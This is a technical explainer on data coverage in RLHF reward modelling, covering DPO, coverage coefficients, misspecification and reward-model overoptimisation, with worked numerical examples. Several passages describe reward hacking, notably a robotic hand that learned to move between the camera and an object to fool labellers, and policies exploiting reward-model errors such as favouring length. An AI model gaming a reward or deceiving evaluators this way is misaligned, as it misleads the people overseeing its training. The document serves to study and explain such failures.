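# Data coverage when reward models learn from the samples of a changing policy

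## How a reward model is trained and how the policy moves away from its data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write down what makes an answer good but most people can say which of two answers is better. Developers collect such comparisons, fit a *reward model* to predict them, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from answers that a language model generated earlier, and training the language model then changes the answers it produces. *Coverage* is how well the labelled answers represent the new ones. When coverage is poor, the reward model is scoring answers unlike those people judged.

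RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026) places it alongside supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks results such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Preference data coverage matters when no such check exists and the score comes from a learned model.

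### From comparisons to scores

In this literature, a *policy* is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, where π(a|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response a. Preference training starts from a *reference policy*, π0, usually a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on good example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers sample two responses from π0 for each of many prompts and ask a labeller which is better. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, used 33,000 prompts for this stage and 31,000 for the policy training that followed, according to the RLHF Book.

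The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,a), and that the chance of a labeller preferring a1 to a2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a1 preferred to a2 | x) = σ(r(x,a1) − r(x,a2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The reward model, written r̂, is a network that approximates r. A common construction, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes, takes the fine-tuned language model and adds a final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average, over all labelled pairs, of

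−log σ(r̂(x,a⁺) − r̂(x,a⁻)),

where a⁺ is the response the labeller preferred and a⁻ the other one. If r̂ puts the preferred response one point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If r̂ puts it one point behind, the loss is 1.31.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt leaves it unchanged, and comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward. More important for coverage, the loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so a badly wrong score on a kind of response that appears once in a thousand samples barely affects it.

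### From scores to a new policy

The developers next train the policy to maximise

E[r̂(x,a)] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that π writes, of log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π comes to favour responses that π0 seldom gave. The weight β sets the price of that movement, so a large β holds the policy near the reference. The usual optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

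According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty serves partly to stop the policy from producing outputs too different from those in the reward model's training data.

The objective has an exact solution:

π(a|x) = π0(a|x)·exp(r̂(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

or, in words, π(a|x) is proportional to π0(a|x)·exp(r̂(x,a)/β). The factor Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, only makes the probabilities add up to one. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, calls the result an exponential tilt of the reference policy. To see why it is optimal, one can rewrite the objective for any policy π as β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to the tilted policy. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π is the tilted policy. With the true reward r in place of r̂, the same formula gives the *target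 policy*, which is what the developers would get from a perfect reward model.

The exponential makes rare responses matter. Suppose that π0 gives some odd kind of response once in 100,000 samples, and that r̂ scores it three points above everything else. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies its weight by about 20, and it stays rare, at one in 5,000. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is exp(12), about 163,000, and the odd response makes up 62% of the policy's samples. If the three points are a mistake, the data are unlikely to correct it, because 10,000 pairs from π0 contain 20,000 responses, and most likely none of them is of this kind.

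Kang shows that if every score lies between −B and B, the tilt changes no response's probability by more than a factor of exp(2B/β), and it gives no probability to responses that π0 rules out. This factor can still be large. With B = 2 and β = 0.25, it is about nine million. Real training also only approximates the exact solution. The formula is a better guide to the direction in which the policy moves than to how far it moves.

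### Why the two models depend on each other

The reward model determines which responses the new policy favours, and it then needs to score those responses accurately. This problem is already present in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of RLHF to language models, where a reward model that learned from the starting policy's samples has to score the samples of a different policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the data match the policy at the first policy update but not from the second onward. After that, unless the reward model can express human preferences exactly, the parameters that best fit those preferences on the old responses are generally not the ones that best fit them on the new responses. The familiar symptom is *overoptimisation*,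 in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

If the held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training comparisons, the odd response in the example above will be missing from both, so high accuracy on the held-out set does not show that the reward model would score that response correctly. The developers also cannot label the responses they need in advance, because those responses come from a policy that does not exist until they have trained it.

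### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(x,a) = β·log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only their difference, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy alone:

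−log σ( β·log(π(a⁺|x)/π0(a⁺|x)) − β·log(π(a⁻|x)/π0(a⁻|x)) ).

The quantity β·log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) is the policy's *implicit reward*. With β = 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference has an implicit reward of 0.23. Training becomes a classification problem on the labelled pairs and requires no sampling or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this expression can represent every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a per-prompt constant, which comparisons cannot determine.

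Theorists often work with DPO because there is only one thing to estimate. In Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, the DPO loss is maximum likelihood for the preference probabilities that a policy implies, and learning the target policy is the same problem as learning the labellers' true preferences. Kang shows that if DPO and RLHF both optimise perfectly over matching classes of functions, DPO produces the same policy in each round as RLHF does by fitting a reward model and tilting π0. A theorem about DPO then also holds for RLHF. The correspondence is looser for real networks, which developers train for a limited number of steps.

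Coverage remains a problem under DPO because the loss constrains the implicit reward only on pairs in the dataset. For any other response, the policy's probabilities depend on how the network generalises.

### On-policy and off-policy, online and offline

Papers in this field use *on-policy*, *off-policy*, *offline* and *online* loosely, and much of the confusion about coverage comes from mixing them up. A response is on-policy if it comes from the policy being trained and off-policy if it comes from any other policy. *Offline* and *online* describe when the labels are collected. Offline learning uses a fixed set of comparisons, while online learning adds new ones during training. Whether the policy learns through a reward model or directly from preferences is a separate choice.

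Online learning need not be on-policy, as *BPO* (2024) points out, because the new comparisons may involve responses from an earlier version of the policy. *Humanline* (2025) follows the common practice of shortening "online on-policy" to "online" and "offline off-policy" to "offline", which hides this difference. Kim and colleagues concede in a footnote that the methods they analyse are only partially online, since the labels come in batches between updates. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) observes that developers who use RLHF often repeat the whole sequence of feedback, fitting and policy training several times. A project can therefore be offline within a round and online across rounds.

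DPO in its original form is an offline method. Developers who use a public dataset may not have the model that wrote the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise training a reference policy on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between it and the unavailable model. The DPO loss does not require old data, however. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a variant in which the current model writes both responses at every step and another language model picks the preferred one.

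Standard RLHF is the case most likely to mislead, because its reinforcement learning is on-policy but its reward model's data does not stay so. PPO trains on fresh samples from the current policy, while the comparisons used to train the reward model become off-policy as soon as the policy changes. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline algorithms that share one loss and differ only in where the responses come from. In the online version, the current policy writes the responses and a preference model judges them. That model is fitted to the same fixed comparisons that the offline version learns from, so the online version adds no new human judgements.

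| Procedure | Who wrote the responses that people or an AI annotator labelled | When those labels arrived | What the policy learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | The reference policy | Before policy training | A reward model's scores on its current responses |
| DPO in its original form | The reference policy, or an unknown model behind a public dataset | Before policy training | The labelled pairs |
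| DPO with online AI feedback | The current policy | During training | The labelled pairs |
| "Online" algorithm of Tang and colleagues | Whichever models wrote the fixed dataset | Before policy training | A preference model's verdicts on its current responses |
| RLHF with new labels during training | The reference policy, then the current policy | Before and during training | A reward model's scores on its current responses |

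### The gold reward model

Checking whether a reward model still scores a changing policy's responses accurately requires knowing their true quality at many stages of training, and human labels on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true quality. This *gold* reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

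This set-up makes it easier to study questions that would otherwise each need a new round of labelling. Gao and colleagues, for instance, used it to test the effect of the KL penalty. In their runs the penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

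The design is still in use with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed reference policy, which made 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only about 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. Their theorem assumes that the developers choose the pairs without knowing the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. They selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy instead of training a policy. This imitates the exact solution of the KL objective but not the path that PPO takes.

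In all these experiments, the judge is a learned model. Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation that a gold model doesn't account for the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Casper and colleagues describe an example of this gap, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for it, because the labellers were judging flat images and could not tell the difference. Gao and colleagues add that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so results may not carry over to human judges. If a proxy shares the gold model's errors, the experiment will probably make the proxy look more reliable than people would find it.

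The gold model also has a coverage problem. It learned from a finite set of human comparisons, and a policy that has moved far from the proxy's data may well have moved outside the gold model's data too. The gold model's score is still the truth by definition, although no person has checked it on such responses.

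## How coverage is measured

Developers can measure a reward model's error only on labelled responses. A coverage coefficient converts that error into an upper bound on the error under another policy, whose responses nobody has labelled. Several such coefficients are in use, defined for different sets of policies and under different assumptions about the reward model's mistakes. For the same model and data, their values can differ by many orders of magnitude.

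### The basic inequality

Let e(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − r(x,a) be the reward model's error, let μ be the distribution of the labelled responses, and let w = π/μ be the density ratio, the probability of a response under the new policy divided by its probability in the data. Suppose for now that the prompts are the same in both. The average size of the error under π is then a weighted average over the data:

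E_π|e| = E_μ[w·|e|].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

E_π|e| ≤ √(E_μ[w²]) · √(E_μ[e²]).

The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the data. The first depends only on the two distributions. The *chi-square divergence* χ²(π‖μ) is the average of (w − 1)² under μ, and because w averages to 1 under μ, E_μ[w²] equals 1 + χ²(π‖μ). This gives the inequality behind most of the theory:

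E_π|e| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖μ)) · √(E_μ[e²]).

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses √(1 + χ²) as its coverage coefficient to bound the gap between a policy π's objective under the learned reward and under the true reward. The KL penalty is the same in both objectives, so it cancels and leaves only the reward error. The bound requires χ² to be finite and the data to give some probability to every response that π can produce.

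1 + χ² is also E_π[w], the average density ratio over the new policy's own responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity but defines χ² with a factor of one half, so its version is E_π[w] = 1 + 2χ².

The inequality is exact when the size of the error is proportional to w, that is, when the reward model is worst on the responses whose probability the new policy has raised most. If the error is equally large everywhere, moving to the new policy does not increase it. Optimising against r̂ moves the policy towards the first case, because it raises the probability of responses that r̂ overrates. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) consider any method that samples from a base policy and uses an imperfect reward model to pick a response. For each such method, they construct a true reward and a reward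 model for which the method falls short of a well-covered comparison policy by at least a quarter of √(C·E_μ[e²]), where C is the limit on that policy's average density ratio. No such method can therefore avoid the square-root growth in the worst case, up to a constant.

### One prompt with three responses

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 0.5.

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Target probability | Density ratio |
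|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 26 |

The target probabilities come from the exact solution, with Z = 2.11. The average density ratio under the target policy is 8.0, so χ² is 7.0 and the factor in the inequality is √8.0, or about 2.8.

If the reward model is right about A and B but wrong by 1 about C, its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is √0.01 = 0.1. Its mean absolute error under the target policy is 0.26, which is 2.6 times as large, close to the limit of 2.8. If the model were instead wrong by 1 about A alone, its root-mean-square error under the reference policy would be 0.95, and its mean absolute error under the target policy would be only 0.43.

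The shortage is easier to see by counting comparisons. Of 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy, about 20 compare C with a different response, and only about two of those compare it with B. Of 1,000 pairs sampled from the target policy, about 380 compare C with a different response, including about 160 that compare it with B. A reward model trained on 20 noisy comparisons involving C can easily be off by 1 in its estimate of C's reward, and C makes up a quarter of the target policy's responses.

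### Centring errors by prompt

The inequality treats e as if r̂ and r were on the same scale, but comparisons determine each prompt's scores only up to an additive constant. A reward model that scores A, B and C at 10, 11 and 12 has an error of 10 on every response and still leads to the right policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states that Bradley–Terry training can at best make r̂(x,a) − r(x,a) − c(x) small on average over the data, for some constant c(x) for each prompt x.

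The remedy is to subtract each prompt's average error before measuring anything. What remains is the variance of the error within a prompt. It has a direct meaning for comparisons: when two responses to a prompt come independently from μ, the mean squared error in their predicted reward difference is exactly twice this variance. Repeating the Cauchy–Schwarz step with centred errors gives

|E_π[e] − E_μ[e]| ≤ √χ²(π‖μ) · √(average within-prompt variance of e under μ).

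In the example, the factor falls from 2.8 to 2.6. The constants c(x) cancel when we compare two policies on the same prompts, so centring loses no information needed to choose between them.

Large reward differences are also hard to measure, because the logistic curve that converts them to win rates flattens. A reward lead of 6 wins 99.8% of comparisons, not much more than a lead of 3, so even a large dataset barely separates them. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, include a factor of e^B in their results for preference data, where B is the largest possible reward, and note that such a factor is common in the field. This factor applies in addition to coverage, so the rewards of responses that nearly always win can be poorly determined even when the data contains many such responses.

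### Density ratios for all policies, for one, and within a KL ball

The strictest measure, which Song and colleagues call global coverage and write C_glo, is the largest density ratio that any policy could have on any response. A policy may put all its weight on one response, so C_glo is one divided by the probability that the reference policy gives its rarest response. In the example, C_glo is 100, so the mean squared error under any policy is at most 100 times the mean squared error on the data.

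Most of those policies are irrelevant, so a natural simplification is to look only at the target policy. Its largest density ratio is 26. Kang's limit on the tilt is 55 here, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues note that the ratio for KL-regularised policies can in general come that close to the limit. The ratio would be only 2.5 at β = 2, and almost 100 at β = 0.1, where the target policy produces C nearly every time.

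Covering the target policy is not enough by itself, however, because developers do not get the target policy. They get π̂, the policy that is best according to r̂. A standard decomposition, which Zhao and colleagues review, bounds the loss in the true objective by

E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r],

where π* is the target policy. The first term is small if the reward model doesn't underrate the target policy's responses. The second is small if it doesn't overrate the responses of the policy that it selected itself, and nobody knows in advance which responses those will be. Guarantees for plain optimisation therefore usually ask for coverage of every candidate policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues call a guarantee that needs only the comparison policy's coverage the gold standard. The methods that reach it are typically pessimistic, meaning that they mark down responses on which the data are thin.

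A compromise is to cover every policy that a KL penalty would permit. Song and colleagues define C_ε as the largest density ratio among policies whose KL divergence from the reference, averaged over prompts, is at most ε. The target policy in the example has a divergence of 0.92. The largest ratio among all policies within that limit is about 34, which comes from putting as much weight as possible on C. This is better than 100 and not much worse than 26.

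A small KL divergence permits very large density ratios. If a policy writes some response in 10% of its samples, the reference policy writes it once in a million, and all other responses stay in proportion, the density ratio for that response is 100,000 and the factor √(1 + χ²) is 100. The KL divergence is only about 1.06, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. Song and colleagues note that, in general, the ratio can grow as fast as exp(ε/π(a|x)), so they have to assume that C_ε is reasonably small. Their theorem also requires a wide KL ball, whose radius is twice the largest absolute learned reward, divided by β. In the three-response example, with learned rewards between −2 and 2, the radius is 8. No policy in that example can be further than log 100 = 4.6 from the reference, so the ball contains all of them and C_ε is again 100.

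A bound on the chi-square divergence (χ²) also bounds the KL divergence, but the converse does not hold. By Jensen's inequality, exp(KL) is at most 1 + χ², as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes, and the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. Huang, Zhan and colleagues cite this as their reason for preferring χ² as a measure of how far a reward model's accuracy transfers.

### Prompt shift and policy shift

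So far the prompts have been the same in the data and in use. If they are not, the density ratio for a prompt and response together is the ratio for the prompt times the ratio for the response. Tang, Chen and He use this to split their coefficient:

√(1 + χ²) ≤ C_prompt · C_policy.

C_prompt is the root-mean-square ratio of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency among the labelled prompts. C_policy is the root-mean-square density ratio of the responses to a single prompt, taken at the prompt where this value is largest.

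Suppose coding questions are 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts in use. Then C_prompt is √(0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9), about 1.7. If every prompt also has the policy factor of 2.8 from the example, the error can grow by a factor of 4.7. Labelling more coding questions lowers C_prompt but doesn't improve coverage of rare responses, which needs a separate fix. Multiplying the two factors can overstate the error growth, because a single badly covered prompt sets C_policy for all prompts.

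### Measures that use the reward model's structure

Density ratios do not account for how a reward model generalises. They allow the error on C to be unrelated to the errors on A and B. A real reward model can express only a limited set of functions, so what it learns about one response constrains what it can predict about others.

Zhao and colleagues build this into their coefficient. For direct ratings, D² is the smallest number such that, for any two reward functions R and R′ the model can express and any prompt and response,

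(R(x,a) − R′(x,a))² ≤ D² · E_μ[(R − R′)²],

with μ given by the reference policy. If the true reward is one of these functions, D² limits the squared error on *every single response* to D² times the mean squared error on the data. It does not involve a target policy or β. For preference data they subtract a prompt-dependent offset b(x) on the left and use the within-prompt variance on the right.

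With unrestricted rewards in the three-response example, two reward functions can differ on C alone, so D² for ratings is 1/0.01 = 100. For preferences, with the offset at the reference policy's average, it is 99. If the reward must be a multiple of one known feature, with values 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, D² for ratings drops to 4/0.13, or about 31. Zhao and colleagues show that when rewards are linear in d features, some sampling distribution brings D² down to the order of d, but an ordinary reference policy may be far from that distribution.

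D² can exceed the largest density ratio, so it is not simply a sharper version of that ratio. With 1,000 equally common prompts like this one and unrestricted rewards, the largest density ratio remains 100, but D² is 100,000 because the whole error could fall on one response to one prompt. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that neither D² nor the KL-ball coefficient contains the other. Their sample-size theorems for an intermediate policy depend on D².

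Kim and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the spread of features under two policies, and they use this measure in their convergence results for repeated collection. Let φ(x,a) be a vector of d features, and let V(π) be the covariance matrix of φ under π after subtracting each prompt's average. This centring suits preference data. The coverage of π′ by π is the smallest C for which C·V(π) − V(π′) has no negative eigenvalue. This means that the within-prompt variance of any weighted sum of features is at most C times as large under π′ as under π. A reward error that is linear in the features is such a sum, so C limits how much its variance can grow from π to π′.

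Kim and colleagues show that this coefficient is never larger than the maximum density ratio. In the example, the ratio is 26, and the coefficient is about 20 with a separate feature for each response and 5.6 with the single feature.

| Measure | What it limits | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio, all policies | Growth of mean squared error under any policy | 100 |
| Largest density ratio, target policy | Growth of mean squared error under the target policy | 26 |
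| Largest density ratio, KL ball of radius 0.92 | Growth of mean squared error under any policy in the ball | 34 |
| √(1 + χ²) | Mean absolute error under the target policy, relative to root-mean-square error on the data | 2.8 |
| D² for ratings | Squared error on any response, relative to mean squared error on the data | 100 unrestricted, 31 with one feature |
| Covariance coverage | Growth of within-prompt error variance under the target policy | 20 unrestricted, 5.6 with one feature |

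Three of the rows give mean squared errors, so it is their square roots (10, 5.1 and 5.8) that can be compared directly with 2.8.

### Long responses

Real responses have hundreds of tokens, and density ratios multiply from token to token. If the reference policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and C_glo is at least 10⁶⁰. Small differences between the policies also accumulate. If 1 + χ² is only 1.05 at each token, regardless of the tokens before it, then its value for the whole 200-token response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and the factor in the inequality is 131.

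Measured values are much worse. Song and colleagues trained models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to write summaries of at most 53 tokens. After DPO, the KL divergence from the reference policy was 45 for the smaller model and 69 for the larger. After their own variant, which adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples, it was 27 and 49. Since 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), even a divergence of 27 puts √(1 + χ²) relative to the reference policy above 700,000. A guarantee that contains such a large factor is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

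If developers have both the new policy and the model that wrote the labelled responses, they can compute the log density ratio of any sampled response exactly by summing the differences in token log-probabilities. The average of these log ratios over the new policy's samples is a good estimate of the KL divergence. χ² is harder to estimate because it averages the ratios themselves, and nearly all of the total can come from a few enormous ratios that the sample will probably miss. If an unknown model or a person wrote the labelled responses, developers don't have the ratio's denominator and can't estimate even the KL divergence.

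Density ratios also determine how useful old responses are after reweighting. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to χ². By the usual formula, 1,000 reference responses in the three-response example are equivalent to about 1,000/8.0 = 125 from the target policy. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) samples are both necessary and sufficient. This requirement is milder than one based on χ² because rare, huge weights do not dominate it, but at a KL divergence of 27 it is still more than 500 billion samples.

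Coverage can also be measured by how often the density ratio is large, which avoids relying on a single number that can become enormous. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines the *coverage profile* as the probability, under the distribution that needs covering, that the density ratio is at least N. In the example it is 0.26 at N = 10 and zero at N = 30. If no error exceeds M, the mean absolute error under π is at most N times its value on the data plus M times the profile at N, so a few extremely large ratios can increase the error only by a limited amount. Chen and colleagues developed the profile for pretraining. In their graph-reasoning experiments, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the profile did not depend on length.

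Another measure is *response coverage*, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the expected number of samples needed for a policy to produce any optimal response, averaged over prompts. It counts all phrasings of a correct answer together, so the number can be moderate even when each phrasing is very unlikely. In the example, it is 100 for the reference policy and about 4 for the target policy. The measure assumes the reward is known, so it shows whether good responses will turn up for labelling but does not bound reward error. Response coverage can also get worse during training. The paper constructs a case with exact rewards and gradients in which the starting policy needs at most six samples on average, but policy-gradient training first makes that number exponentially large even as the expected reward rises.

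Feature-level measures help for a related reason. Two summaries with no sentences in common can still have similar accuracy, tone and length, and if those features determine the reward, labels on one are informative about the other. Suppose the data contained A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.1, and never C. The density ratio for any policy that writes C would be infinite. With the single feature, the covariance coverage of the earlier target distribution would be only 7.3, because comparisons of A with B already show how the reward changes with the feature. Song and colleagues prove a version of this for DPO with linear features. For some datasets that lack the best response, DPO still learns to give that response positive probability, without raising the probability of any response in the data.

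All of this depends on having the right features. Kim and colleagues show that when each response has a feature of its own, their coefficient can still be exponentially large. The problem is worse when a response introduces a new feature direction. If C contains an invented citation and A and B never do, comparing A with B cannot show how much an invented citation should lower the reward. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) states that, for a fixed pool of unlabelled data, its coefficient is finite only if the pool covers every feature direction that the optimal policy uses, and that otherwise no labelling strategy can recover the missing direction.

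Developers can estimate feature covariances from unlabelled samples of both policies, without response probabilities. The features φ can be, for example, the reward model's last-layer activations. But with thousands of features, estimates from a finite sample are least accurate in the directions that the data barely cover. And because the reward model was trained on the old responses, its activations may not reflect a flaw that appears only in new ones.

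## What goes wrong when all comparisons come from the reference policy

A reward model that learns only from the reference policy's responses can go wrong in two ways. Tang, Chen and He bound the reward error under a new policy by a coverage factor times the reward model's error on its training distribution. If the reward model is *realisable*, meaning that it can express the true reward, more comparisons drive the training error towards zero. The remaining problem is variance, because rare responses get few labels and scoring them accurately can take an enormous dataset. If the reward model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true reward, the training error levels off above zero, and more comparisons of the same kind don't help.

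### When the reward model cannot express the preferences

Ackermann and colleagues set out the argument for misspecified models. Let L_π(θ) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on labelled pairs from policy π. With unlimited pairs from the reference policy π0, training finds the parameters θ° that minimise L_π0. For the responses of a later policy π, the best parameters are θ*, which minimise L_π. By definition,

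L_π(θ°) ≥ L_π(θ*).

The two sides are equal if the model is realisable, because the true reward then minimises the loss on any set of pairs. Otherwise the fitted reward model is generally *inconsistent*, meaning it does not approach the best parameters for π as the data grow. The policy updates depend on the reward model's scores, so they are generally inconsistent too, and RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and reinforcement learning.

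A variant of the three-response example shows how this happens. Suppose that A, B and C have lengths 0, 1 and 2, and that the reference policy writes them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, as before. This time C is too long, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model is very simple and can only multiply length by a number θ. With unlimited reference pairs, the best θ is about 0.5, because comparisons of A with B outnumber those of A with C by nine to one. The model therefore gives its highest score to C, the worst response. The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective then produces these policies:

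| Policy | Probability of C | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.97 | −0.88 |

This overoptimisation happens without any shortage of data. If people labelled unlimited pairs from the β = 0.25 policy instead, the best θ would be about −0.3, which correctly ranks C last but wrongly ranks B below A. No θ is right for all three responses, so the best value depends on which pairs the policy generates.

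Real reward models have millions or billions of parameters and can learn that length helps only up to a point, so their misspecification is probably milder than this. The inequality does not give the size of the gap. Ackermann and colleagues also bound the excess loss from above by two terms that remain as the dataset grows, but this bound alone does not rule out the excess loss shrinking to zero. The argument for inconsistency depends on θ° and θ* being different. Reweighting the old comparisons towards the new policy is a natural response because it changes which parameters fit best.

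### When rare responses have too few labels

If the reward model is realisable, enough reference pairs will eventually identify the true reward of every response that the reference policy can write. Kim and colleagues prove a limit on how fast this can happen. For any method that learns only from reference pairs, there are true preferences for which the parameter error after n comparisons is at least on the order of √(C/n), where C is the largest value of their feature-based coverage coefficient over all starting policies within a given distance of the target. Reducing the parameter error to ε therefore requires on the order of C/ε² comparisons, leaving aside factors for the number of features. The KL divergence between the target and the learned policy grows roughly as the square of the parameter error, so reducing it to a small value δ requires on the order of C/δ comparisons.

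The proof uses one prompt and many responses, each with its own feature. The possible target policies are all close to uniform, while the reference policy produces one response nearly every time and divides the remaining probability equally among the others. Most pairs therefore contain the common response twice, so comparing them gives no information. To tell the possible targets apart, a learner needs comparisons that involve each of the rare responses. Here, C grows exponentially with the distance between the reference and target parameters.

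Suppose the reference policy writes one of ten responses in 99.1% of its samples and each of the other nine in 0.1%. If β = 0.1 and the target policy is uniform, each rare response has a reward 0.69 higher than the common one and wins two-thirds of comparisons against it. In 10,000 reference pairs, a given rare response is compared with the common one about 20 times, so the standard error of their estimated reward difference is about 0.5. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 230,000 pairs from the reference policy, but only about 4,000 from the target policy.

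The bound covers every estimator, so neither reweighting nor a better loss function can get round it with the same labels. However, it describes a severe worst case, in which a label on one response gives no information about any other. Features that responses share can make C much smaller. Fresh data does not remove the whole sample requirement. Kim and colleagues review earlier proofs that any learner starting from a badly skewed policy, online or offline, may need about C samples before it is likely to see the best response even once. A learner confined to the reference policy also faces the factor of 1/ε², because its later samples are no more informative than its first ones.

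### Overoptimisation curves

In their gold-model experiments of 2022, Gao and colleagues optimised each proxy reward model in two ways: with PPO, and with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

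best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R(d) = d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and takes about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence to fall back. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not expect it to hold for very small movements.

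More data and larger reward models both helped. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score over one pass, but four times as much data improved it substantially. At a fixed 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

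Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to policies leaving the reward model's training distribution. Their example is a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. The experiments cannot show how much of the downturn comes from misspecification and how much from variance. The proxies were smaller than the gold model, so they may have been unable to reproduce it, and they were also trained on a limited number of labels. Using a larger proxy would not clearly separate the two causes, because it can express more functions and may also learn more from the same labels.

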